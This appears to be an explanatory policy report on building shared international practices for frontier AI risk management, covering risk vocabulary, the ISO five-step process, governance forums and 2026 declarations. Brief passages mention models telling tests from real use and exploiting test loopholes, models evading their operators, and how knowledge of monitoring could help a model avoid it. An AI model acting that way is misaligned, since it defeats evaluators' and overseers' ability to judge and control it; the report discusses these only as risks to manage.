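# Developing shared international practices for managing frontier AI risks

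## What frontier AI risk management is and how a practice becomes shared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems people build on them. Frontier AI risk management means identifying how such a model could cause harm, estimating how likely and severe the harm would be, judging whether the risk is acceptable, and reducing it if it is not. Developers do most of this work today, each using its own methods. International bodies have to decide which parts everyone should do in the same way and how firmly to hold them to it.

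The frontier moves as models improve, so legislators have defined it by the amount of computation used in training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EU law sets the threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California and New York set it at 10²⁶. The state threshold already misses some frontier models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

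Few countries build frontier AI models, but nearly all use them. The second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, attributes 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The same few models run in health, finance and education software worldwide, so one fault can appear in many places at once, including countries whose governments never saw any test results. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, anyone can download, alter and run it, and neither the developer nor its government can recall it. Strict national rules also have limits, because firms can move to countries with looser ones.

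### Hazard, risk and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, which people mix up in everyday speech. *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, defines the three terms for people who draft standards. Its publishers are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two federations of national standards bodies. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and that probability depends on who is exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether people can avoid or limit the damage.

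An AI model's skill at writing code that exploits software flaws is a hazard, because it might help an attacker break into computer systems. If a clinic loses its patient records to an intruder, it suffers harm. The risk is how likely such losses are and how bad they would be, given who can use the model and how well the clinic defends itself. A weaker model that anyone can rent may therefore carry more risk than a highly capable one on an isolated machine, which is a serious hazard but poses almost no risk.

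Definitions differ somewhat between bodies. Guide 51's definition of harm does not fit cyberattacks well, because they mostly cause financial loss and interrupt services. Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) uses a wider definition that includes economic loss and adverse effects on infrastructure. *Name it to tame it*, from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an "AI hazard" as an event in which a system is potentially harmful and an "AI incident" as one that results in actual harm. Under Guide 51, a hazard is a source of harm rather than an event. The meaning of "risk" also varies. ISO's general guidance uses it for unexpected good outcomes as well as bad ones, and ISO and IEC warn that the difference often causes confusion. Two companies that both report "low risk" may therefore be reporting different things, so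 vocabulary is the easiest place to begin a shared practice.

### The five steps, with one example

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, gives general guidance that any organisation can use. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), or ISO/IEC 23894, follows it clause by clause and adds AI-specific advice where needed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) condenses the process into five steps: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping run alongside all of them.

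Suppose a developer has trained a new coding model. In planning, it writes down what the model is for, who will use it, where its own responsibility ends and how much risk it will accept. Under Guide 51, it should identify both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier does not intend but that predictable human behaviour can bring about. Here the intended use is writing and repairing software, and a foreseeable misuse is breaking into networks. The limit on risk can be a capability threshold, which the model crosses if it can, for example, break into a well-defended network without expert help. It can also be a risk threshold, which caps the harm the model may add, for example at $3 million a year in extra losses from a certain type of attack. Ziosi and colleagues observe that frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, as a stand-in for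 risk. The developer should set either kind of limit before it sees any test results, because otherwise it will be tempted to adjust the limit to suit the model.

Identification means listing the ways the model could lead to harm. In one example from Ziosi and colleagues, criminal groups of moderate means attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The model gathers the targets' email addresses, generates the malicious code and writes convincing messages that trick staff into opening it. The developer also has to consider the conditions around the model, such as whether it can browse the internet or run programs and whether anyone can open an account. Ziosi and colleagues judge that company safety frameworks focus less on these conditions than on the model's abilities, although the conditions determine who can use those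 abilities.

In analysis, the developer estimates the likelihood and severity of each route to harm. It might have the model attack a replica of a company network and record how far it gets. The score measures the model's ability, but not how many criminals would use the model, whom they would target or what the victims would lose. An analyst must estimate those separately and compare them with what attackers can already do without it. Suppose that without the model, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000, for a yearly loss of $2 million. If the model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the loss rises to $6 million, of which the model accounts for $4 million. Real estimates of every factor are far less certain, and Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to use test scores in such a calculation.

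Risk evaluation compares the estimate with the limit from the planning stage. In the example, the $4 million estimate exceeds the $3 million limit, so the developer cannot accept the risk as it stands. The term can be confusing because AI developers use "evaluation" alone to mean a test of a model, which is part of the analysis step.

Mitigation then reduces the risk. ISO and IEC rank the measures in Guide 51: inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. They use this order because safety built into the product tends to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people can ignore instructions. For the coding model, safe design would mean keeping attack techniques out of the training data, which is hard because defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filters that block suspicious requests and staff who watch for abusive accounts act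 as guards. A written policy against hacking is information, and under Guide 51 it cannot replace the other two. The developer then repeats the analysis with the safeguards in place. If the safeguards cut the added loss to $2 million, the developer can release the model, record the remaining risk and keep checking its guesses against what attackers do.

### Why standards for narrow AI fit badly

Standards bodies wrote most AI risk standards for narrow AI, systems with one job, such as reading X-rays or scoring loan applications. ISO/IEC 23894, for example, refers to technologies that organisations deploy "for specific use cases". A bank can list what its loan model does and test each item. A frontier developer cannot complete such a list, because customers keep finding new uses. It is also unclear who should be responsible for the list. The standards assign duties to separate roles such as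 producer, provider and customer, but Microsoft and Google are both producers and providers, and a customer who retrains a model for a new purpose becomes something like a producer.

A second difficulty is that developers learn what a frontier model can do only after they have made it. A manufacturer knows a heater's voltage from the drawings, but Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. Testing the trained model helps, but testers may give it fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A test that finds no sign of a hazard is therefore weak evidence that the hazard is absent, and developers may need to add to the list of hazards after release.

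Formal standards also develop more slowly than frontier AI. The abilities of the best systems improve significantly from month to month, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), a study of a standard format for listing the components of an AI system, reports that a formal standard usually takes 24 to 36 months at ISO and IEC and 18 to 48 months at IEEE, the engineers' professional association. If a committee started work now on a test for today's models, the test would be published several generations of models later.

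The five steps are still useful. OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* compared existing AI frameworks and found that all of them follow a similar, sometimes functionally equivalent, process. ISO published ISO 31000 in 2018 and confirmed it without change in 2023, though a revision is now due. The general process seems to age slowly, but the details of each step, such as which abilities to test for, which tools to use and what limit to apply, go out of date quickly. Most of the disagreement between countries and companies is about these details.

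### From company policy to law

A practice can take several forms before it becomes shared. Testing a model's hacking skills before release, for example, would normally begin as company policy. The developer writes into its safety framework that it will run the test and how it will respond to a given result. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The people who write the rule know the model and can amend the rule within days. They can also loosen it when a rival is about to release a model, and outsiders have few ways to notice because no standardised external audit exists.

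Technical guidance explains the test well enough for another team to repeat it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Novices work through a simulated version of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. The same design would suit a simulated break-in. Guidance helps laboratories share know-how and is easy to update, but it isn't binding. When industry writes it, the firms under scrutiny also choose the test method.

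A voluntary commitment is a firm's public promise to follow a practice. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries pledged to publish safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies made their own pledges that December. Such promises can cover firms in different countries without a treaty, and they give governments and journalists something to hold a firm to. However, Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found firms fulfilled earlier commitments unevenly.

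A formal standard turns the practice into requirements that an assessor can check, and national bodies from many countries agree to the text. This makes the practice more precise and legitimate, but it takes two or three years. Companies can still ignore a standard unless a law or contract requires it, and some standards do not allow certification. ISO says this is true of ISO 31000, so an auditor cannot certify a company's claim that it "follows ISO 31000".

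Laws can bind developers who would not adopt a practice voluntarily. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require certain disclosures about frontier risks. But major legislation takes years, each legislature covers only its own territory, and a threshold written into a statute, such as 10²⁶ operations, is hard to update as the technology changes. Legislators can avoid some of these problems by leaving the detail to a separate document. The EU did this with its Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act.

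One form can also lead to another. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) suggests that developers first agree among themselves, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum, and that standards bodies then take up the result and bring in everyone else. A precedent in software is IEEE's POSIX standard, which went through several rounds of drafts and ballots before it became an ISO/IEC standard. This route saves time, but those who join later get a text whose main choices the developers have already made.

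### The case for common methods, and against fixing them early

The most immediate benefit of shared practices is that test results become easier to compare. Ziosi and colleagues report that small differences in prompts and set-up can change results considerably. If one laboratory gives its model ten attempts at a break-in and another gives two, a government comparing the scores learns little about which model is more dangerous. Common methods would also spare developers from repeating much the same test for every country. The OECD expects compatible frameworks to lower the costs of compliance and enforcement. Avoiding repeat tests is especially useful for dangerous abilities, because realistic tests are slow, expensive and sometimes a security risk.

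A common rule also changes incentives. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and Bengio and colleagues describe governments in a similar position when they suspect that other countries are skipping safety measures. If every developer must run the same test, being cautious puts each of them at less of a disadvantage. This only works if the rule covers the serious competitors and someone checks that they comply, because developers that follow the rule would otherwise lose ground to those that ignore it.

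The counterargument is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": waiting for proof can leave society exposed, but acting early can entrench measures that do not work. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* records a stronger concern that abilities emerge too fast for any agreed list of warning signs to be accurate, and that experts may never agree on one. Uniformity is also risky, because if all developers rely on one test and models learn to pass it for the wrong reasons, every developer has the same blind spot, which a variety of tests might have exposed. International agreement also leaves countries less room to experiment and find out which rules work.

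Early standards may also favour incumbents. Large developers can afford to send staff to committees for three years and to run whatever costly test results, while newcomers may be unable to do either. But delay does not obviously help newcomers. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that when formal bodies are slow, the practices of the biggest platforms become the standard by default and are then hard to undo. It contrasts this with TCP/IP, the protocols behind the internet, which came from an open, fast-moving process while the more rigid effort to develop a rival set, OSI, fell behind.

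On balance, the objections are stronger against fixing the test than against requiring developers to test. A standard could require the developer of the coding model to set its limit in advance and to disclose how many attempts and which tools the model had. Those requirements would still be useful if a better test appeared next spring. The choice of test can stay in guidance that is revised every few months.

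## Choosing who agrees and in what form

A few governments with similar views can write common requirements and update the guidance quickly, but countries outside the group have little reason to follow the result. A body open to every country has a better claim to speak for all of them, but it usually takes years. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) treats this as a trade-off between three qualities. Responsiveness means writing and revising standards fast enough to keep up with AI. Expertise means having enough technical knowledge to write requirements that an assessor can check. Legitimacy depends on whether the affected countries and groups took part and endorse the outcome.

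The paper compares three groups of countries whose AI safety institutes could work on standards together. These institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced models.

| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards that suit the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, shared testing methods |
| The United States and China, perhaps with others | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
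| All countries, through ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Vocabulary, technical interfaces |

These ratings are judgements from August 2024, and two of them now look doubtful. The like-minded group consists of the eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration of May 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the autumn of 2026 the United States did not join two major international statements on frontier AI safety. The other ten can still agree quickly, but most of the companies they want to influence are under US jurisdiction.

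The all-country group gets a low mark for expertise because national standards bodies are generalists. Companies can fill that gap, and OpenAI already takes part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI, according to its June 2026 publication *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. But then the firms under scrutiny supply much of the knowledge. To address this, the 2024 paper proposes that safety institutes advise their countries' delegations. It also suggests that a small group could write a standard and then submit it to ISO and IEC, so a government does not have to choose one group for everything.

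### Agreements among like-minded governments

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, about five months after talks began. Its eleven actions include assessing risks before release, sharing information about incidents and protecting model weights from theft. No company has to follow it. In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire in which companies describe how they apply the code. The OECD publishes their answers.

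Officials still maintain the framework, but G7 leaders seem less interested in it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments updated it in May 2026 to include more data sources. When the G7 leaders met in Évian a month later, with the heads of several AI companies at lunch, none of their texts mentioned the Hiroshima process.

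Companies made the Seoul commitments, although the British and South Korean governments arranged them. The 16 developers included firms from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, among them China's Zhipu AI. They had nine months, until the next summit, to publish their safety frameworks. That was quick, and it brought a Chinese developer into the same agreement as OpenAI and Google, but each company chose its own thresholds and no one could penalise a company that fell short.

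The Network is the forum closest to what the 2024 paper described for like-minded states. It was launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members write guidance on testing and run joint tests, neither of which is binding. Because the participants are technical staff, they can revise a method within months. However, the 2024 paper warned that most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff before they could set standards, since their governments had created them mainly to do research and testing.

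The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and was still called CAISI in September 2026. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Its standing within the US government is uncertain. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead and gives NIST a consultative role. Other governments therefore cannot assume that the US government will use the same methods at home that CAISI accepts in the Network.

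The EU Code of Practice has the strongest legal backing of these agreements. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer that refuses to sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

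The Code took about ten months, while formal European standards to support the AI Act have taken much longer. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in 2023, and participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise still counted the approval of the first one as a success. For a regulator that needs rules quickly, a code written by experts under a binding law looks like the better model, at least until the formal standard is ready. But the Code leaves out everyone who does not do business in the EU, and non-European governments had no vote on its text.

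### Bodies open to every country

ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. According to the 2024 paper, in August 2024 it had 39 participating and 26 observing members, had published 31 AI standards and was working on 35 more. Each country sends one delegation, and all participating delegations have an equal vote, so Brazil's or Saudi Arabia's vote counts as much as that of the United States. This is why governments that would ignore a G7 text take the committee's standards seriously. Up to August 2024, the committee had worked mostly on vocabulary and general AI, and little of its work was specific to frontier models.

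Revising a standard can be as slow as writing one. ISO and IEC typically review each standard every five years, although a committee can start earlier. They also charge for most of their standards, so small regulators and start-ups have to pay to read the rules they are expected to follow.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. IEEE's participants are disproportionately American. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, covers far more countries, but critics say its weak procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals. Some large US companies have left the ITU.

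The UN itself has taken on discussion and evidence. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which produces no rules. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states and more than 1,500 written submissions to draw on. Among the participants Tanner and colleagues quote anonymously, some saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape the subject, while others found it abstract. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, when its present mandate ends.

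A separate scientific panel of 40 people from all five UN regions presented its first report at the Geneva meeting. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. This limits the panel's direct influence on standards, but rival governments may accept its findings more readily. A delegation that distrusts an American laboratory's account of a risk could cite the panel instead.

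The UN Security Council, which discussed AI on 23 September 2026 under France's presidency, can in principle bind states. But the United States and China are permanent members with a veto, so it cannot impose anything on either of them. The UN is better placed to give countries a common account of the risks than to decide how developers should test for them.

### What the leading companies proposed in 2026

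By the summer of 2026, the companies themselves were asking for common rules. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares plans from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three want independent testers to examine frontier models before release, and one US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models that are too dangerous. They disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

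Altman put the most emphasis on other countries. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that in July he called for a US-led forum that would set standards and make the technology available to the nations and companies that follow them. OpenAI published a more detailed plan on 21 September. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plan would build on existing safety institutes in ten countries, including Kenya and India, and run standard-setting through CAISI and national industry bodies.

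The plan names three subjects for common standards:

- how to measure the share of a company's AI research that AI systems do on their own, and how fast this is leading towards systems that build their successors;
- which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common severity levels.

OpenAI stressed that these standards would be neither licences nor a mandatory review before release. Each government would decide whether to write them into law. The company compared the arrangement to aviation, where countries share technical standards and keep their national authority. The comparison omits that aviation standards work largely because national regulators make them compulsory and can keep an unsafe airline out of their airspace. OpenAI's plan would leave both steps to governments that may never take them. The plan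 is still useful as a list of topics, especially the first, because outsiders have little idea how much research AI does inside these companies.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing their own standards body. In September OpenAI said that it would work on voluntary industry standards "with or without government support". Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that it would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump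 administration.

The Authority is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. FINRA is effective partly because US law requires most brokers to belong to it and a federal agency approves its rules. The planned Authority would have neither advantage, and no one has described its enforcement powers. It could work quickly, and its expertise would be hard to match. But it would have even less legitimacy than the like-minded group, because three American companies would be writing rules for their competitors. Governments could use its drafts as a starting point if they let other developers and independent experts change them.

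### Two declarations in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, a group of governments asked for something firmer in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories were the president of the European Commission and the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stan puts the figure at 21 countries and the EU on 22 September, and the statement remained open for others to join.

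The signatories called on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

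The Call's signatories on the list of 21 September came from Africa, Asia, the Gulf and Europe, but did not include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. The signatories therefore had almost no control over the companies that build the most capable models. The Call is a political statement and creates no legal duties.

The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November 2026, this time with companies signing alongside governments. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Only five of these nine countries had also signed the Call by 21 September. Germany, Kenya, Singapore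 and South Africa supported the Call but are absent from the Paris list, as is the EU. The United States and China are absent again, and so are Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer.

The Paris signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results. Developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also committed to having ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use, whereas many rules apply only once a model reaches the public. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

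Other passages in the Paris text are weaker than the Call. The Call asked for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, whereas the Paris developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company can decide that a particular review is inappropriate. The Call also asked states to explore an international institution with powers of verification, while the Paris signatories agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism on incidents would help. The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the strength of that promise depends on what each authority requires. The text contains no deadline, and no organisation has the job of checking progress.

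Some dilution was probably necessary to get OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to sign. Whether it was worthwhile depends on the repository and the standard format, which other countries can use without having signed anything if the signatories produce them in the next year.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, which have the most capable models, have mostly stayed out of each other's forums, so their bilateral talks are important even though there have been few of them. In May 2026 both governments said they would work together on AI guardrails. That month the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a planned protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy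 republished.

More concrete steps followed in September, when Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington. The two sides agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits in November, according to both *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) and *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency. Neither report describes a common test, threshold or standard. Xinhua refers to the talks as a dialogue on AI, while the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

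Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an account from a news aggregator, reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump reportedly said that they discussed superintelligence with interest but did not go into a definition. "Minimum guardrails" could mean anything from a telephone line to limits on what a model may do, so it is too early to count the agreement as a shared practice. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

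Trump's view of the danger makes the American position harder to interpret. In September, days before agreeing to the incident channel, he dismissed warnings about AI risks as a "hoax", as eNCA's *OpenAI calls for US to lead global effort on AI standards* (2026) notes. A president can support a crisis channel for reasons that have little to do with model safety, such as avoiding a military misunderstanding, so the channel might survive a change in attitude better than a broad statement of principles would.

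GCSP's piece is more optimistic, based on the two countries' separate documents. It finds that policymakers across rival political systems repeatedly raise four dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot control. It adds that governments increasingly expect testing before release and prompt reporting afterwards. A framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia, for example, requires developers to test for extreme-risk capabilities before release.

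Agreeing on a list of dangers is a start, since negotiators then know which subjects to discuss, but American and Chinese laboratories might still test for different abilities or stop at different results. GCSP's examples also differ in legal force, so a framework from a Chinese laboratory, a voluntary American order and the EU's AI Act do not place comparable duties on developers. GCSP calls loss of control the most debated danger and the hardest to define, yet it is also the one on which the two countries might gain most from each other's research.

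### What rivals can share safely

A government will hesitate to share a method that would make the other side's models more capable or reveal weaknesses in its own, so procedures are usually safer to share than technical details. The 2024 paper reaches a similar conclusion when it assigns incident response and recovery plans to the United States and China, since such plans can build trust without requiring the same values or tolerance for risk.

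For the coding model in the previous section, an American and a Chinese developer could agree to record how many attempts the model had at a simulated break-in, which tools it used and who had the authority to stop its release. They could also use the same words for a serious incident and the same scale of severity. Neither side would learn how to break into anything from this. Sharing the simulated network would be riskier, because a realistic one may copy the defences of an actual bank or power company. Detailed results would show which attacks work. Methods that draw out a model's full ability for a test can also make the model more useful to an attacker.

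Biological tests raise the same problem. Questions that test whether a model would help make a weapon must contain some knowledge of how to make one. If the questions circulate widely, they may also end up in training data, and a high score would then mean little. Governments could instead agree on what a good test must measure, keep the questions secret and compare broad conclusions. GCSP's piece likewise predicts that some evaluations will remain classified while scientists standardise others for open use.

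Both countries have some interest in methods for detecting models that evade their operators, because neither gains from losing control of its own systems. Sharing these methods is less risky than sharing attack techniques, but it still carries some risk. A detailed account of how monitoring works could help someone train a model to avoid it, and research on controlling AI often makes AI more useful too.

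The specialists quoted by Tanner and colleagues suggested even narrower subjects, such as how to respond to an incident with an open-weight model and how to report AI risks that could spread through the financial system. A direct channel would be useful for open-weight models. If American testers found that a Chinese model, already on computers around the world, gave dangerous help with a pathogen, they would need to tell someone who could warn the developer and hosting sites. They could report the model version, the type of harm and its severity without sending the prompts they had used.

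Chinese institutions have shown interest in going further. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-backed research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. Researchers could start by pooling harmless benchmarks, to check whether Chinese and American teams get the same score from the same model before anyone tries this with tests of dangerous abilities.

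### Countries that build no frontier models

According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for everyone else. A country without computing power can still set rules for models on its market, but it will struggle to check a developer's results for itself.

Governments' priorities reflect this. In the consultations before the UN dialogue, they were the only group to put building capacity first, according to Tanner and colleagues, while most other groups put safety first. But the two goals overlap. A regulator with trained staff and access to a test laboratory can decide whether a model is safe enough for its hospitals, instead of having to rely on the developer or another government. The Call for Control acknowledged this overlap in its request for access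 to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions, but it provided no funding.

Poorer countries have different amounts of influence in each forum. They can vote in ISO and IEC if they can pay for experts to attend. They all have a seat at the UN, but its dialogue does not produce standards. Kenya was the only African founder of the Network, and Sierra Leone was the only African country to sign in Paris. The EU consulted widely on its Code, but governments outside the EU, such as those of Senegal and Bangladesh, have no formal say in how it is changed.

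China is courting these countries with its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Analysts at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, note that Serbia, Belarus and Russia are among the founders. One of the analysts, Veronika Blablová, cautions against seeing the organisation mainly as a standards body, since much of its stated purpose concerns development and cooperation on innovation. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were unimpressed, seeing few African members and no clear commitments. Some thought that China helps poorer countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

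American offers tend to make access to AI technology conditional on membership. Altman's forum would supply technology to countries that follow its rules. The G7 has discussed a "trusted partner" arrangement, and The Next Web (2026) says poorer countries had no say in it. Conditional access gives governments that depend on American models a strong reason to join, but it is a weak basis for consent. Access can also disappear quickly. Tanner and colleagues report that several partners in a US-led supply-chain initiative wanted reassurance after Washington delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in the summer of 2026. Countries that adopt a standard to keep their access may abandon it if they can download a comparable Chinese model for free.

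These countries see how models behave in languages and workplaces that developers rarely test, and the same specialists agreed that evaluators need more data from real use. With a common incident form, a health ministry could report a fault once, in terms that every developer and safety institute would understand. Poorer countries would then contribute evidence as well as receive rules, at much lower cost than building their own laboratories to test for dangerous capabilities.

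### Matching the practice to the forum

If governments want every developer to disclose how many attempts a model had in a dangerous-capability test and which tools it could use, the Network is probably the best place to draft the disclosure form, because its members run such tests and can correct the form after using it. The Network should invite institutes from poorer countries while changes are still easy to make. Developers could then adopt the form in their safety frameworks, and the Paris signatories could use it for their shared repository.

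The European Commission could accept a completed form as part of the evidence under its Code, which would give companies a legal reason to fill it in properly. American and Chinese officials would only need to agree on the headings, not exchange the answers. ISO and IEC could start from a version that had already been revised several times. Their members should be free to change it, or the vote of all those countries would add little legitimacy.

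This order does not suit every practice. Setting a limit on acceptable risk involves judging who should bear the harm, so technical staff from ten rich or well-connected governments should not settle it before others have a say. Governments cannot wait for a committee before warning each other about a stolen model, and any two of them can agree immediately on whom to call. Vocabulary can go to ISO and IEC straight away because every other agreement needs it.

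## Deciding which practices are ready to become common standards

Whichever forum writes a standard, it first has to choose which practices to put in it. Four questions help to sort the candidates:

- Do several developers already use the practice?
- Is there evidence that it works?
- Does it fit established risk management?
- Can an outsider check that a developer has done it?

Few frontier AI practices would get a clear "yes" on all four questions today, so a committee that required this would have almost nothing to standardise. The questions are still useful because the work a practice needs depends on which answers are "no". For example, a method that nobody outside the company can check needs better records, while one with no supporting evidence needs experiments.

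### Do several developers already use it?

If several companies use a method, they have shown that it is feasible with real models and real deadlines, and they have probably found some of its faults. The British government drew up an early list of candidates in October 2023, shortly before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described nine:

- scaling up capabilities responsibly, with safeguards tied to thresholds;
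- evaluating and red-teaming models (red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses);
- reporting information about models;
- securing models, including their weights;
- giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities;
- marking AI-generated material;
- researching the risks of AI;
- preventing and monitoring misuse;
- controlling and auditing training data.

"Emerging" was accurate, since the first company safety framework had appeared only a month earlier. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, so it has a stake in their success. METR chose nine elements and checked the twelve documents for them.

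| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
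| Full capability elicitation | 7 |

Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a test shows what a model can actually do. Several ideas on the British list, including thresholds, evaluations and security for model weights, are now common. METR's elements do not include marking AI-generated material or auditing training data, although companies may do both under other policies.

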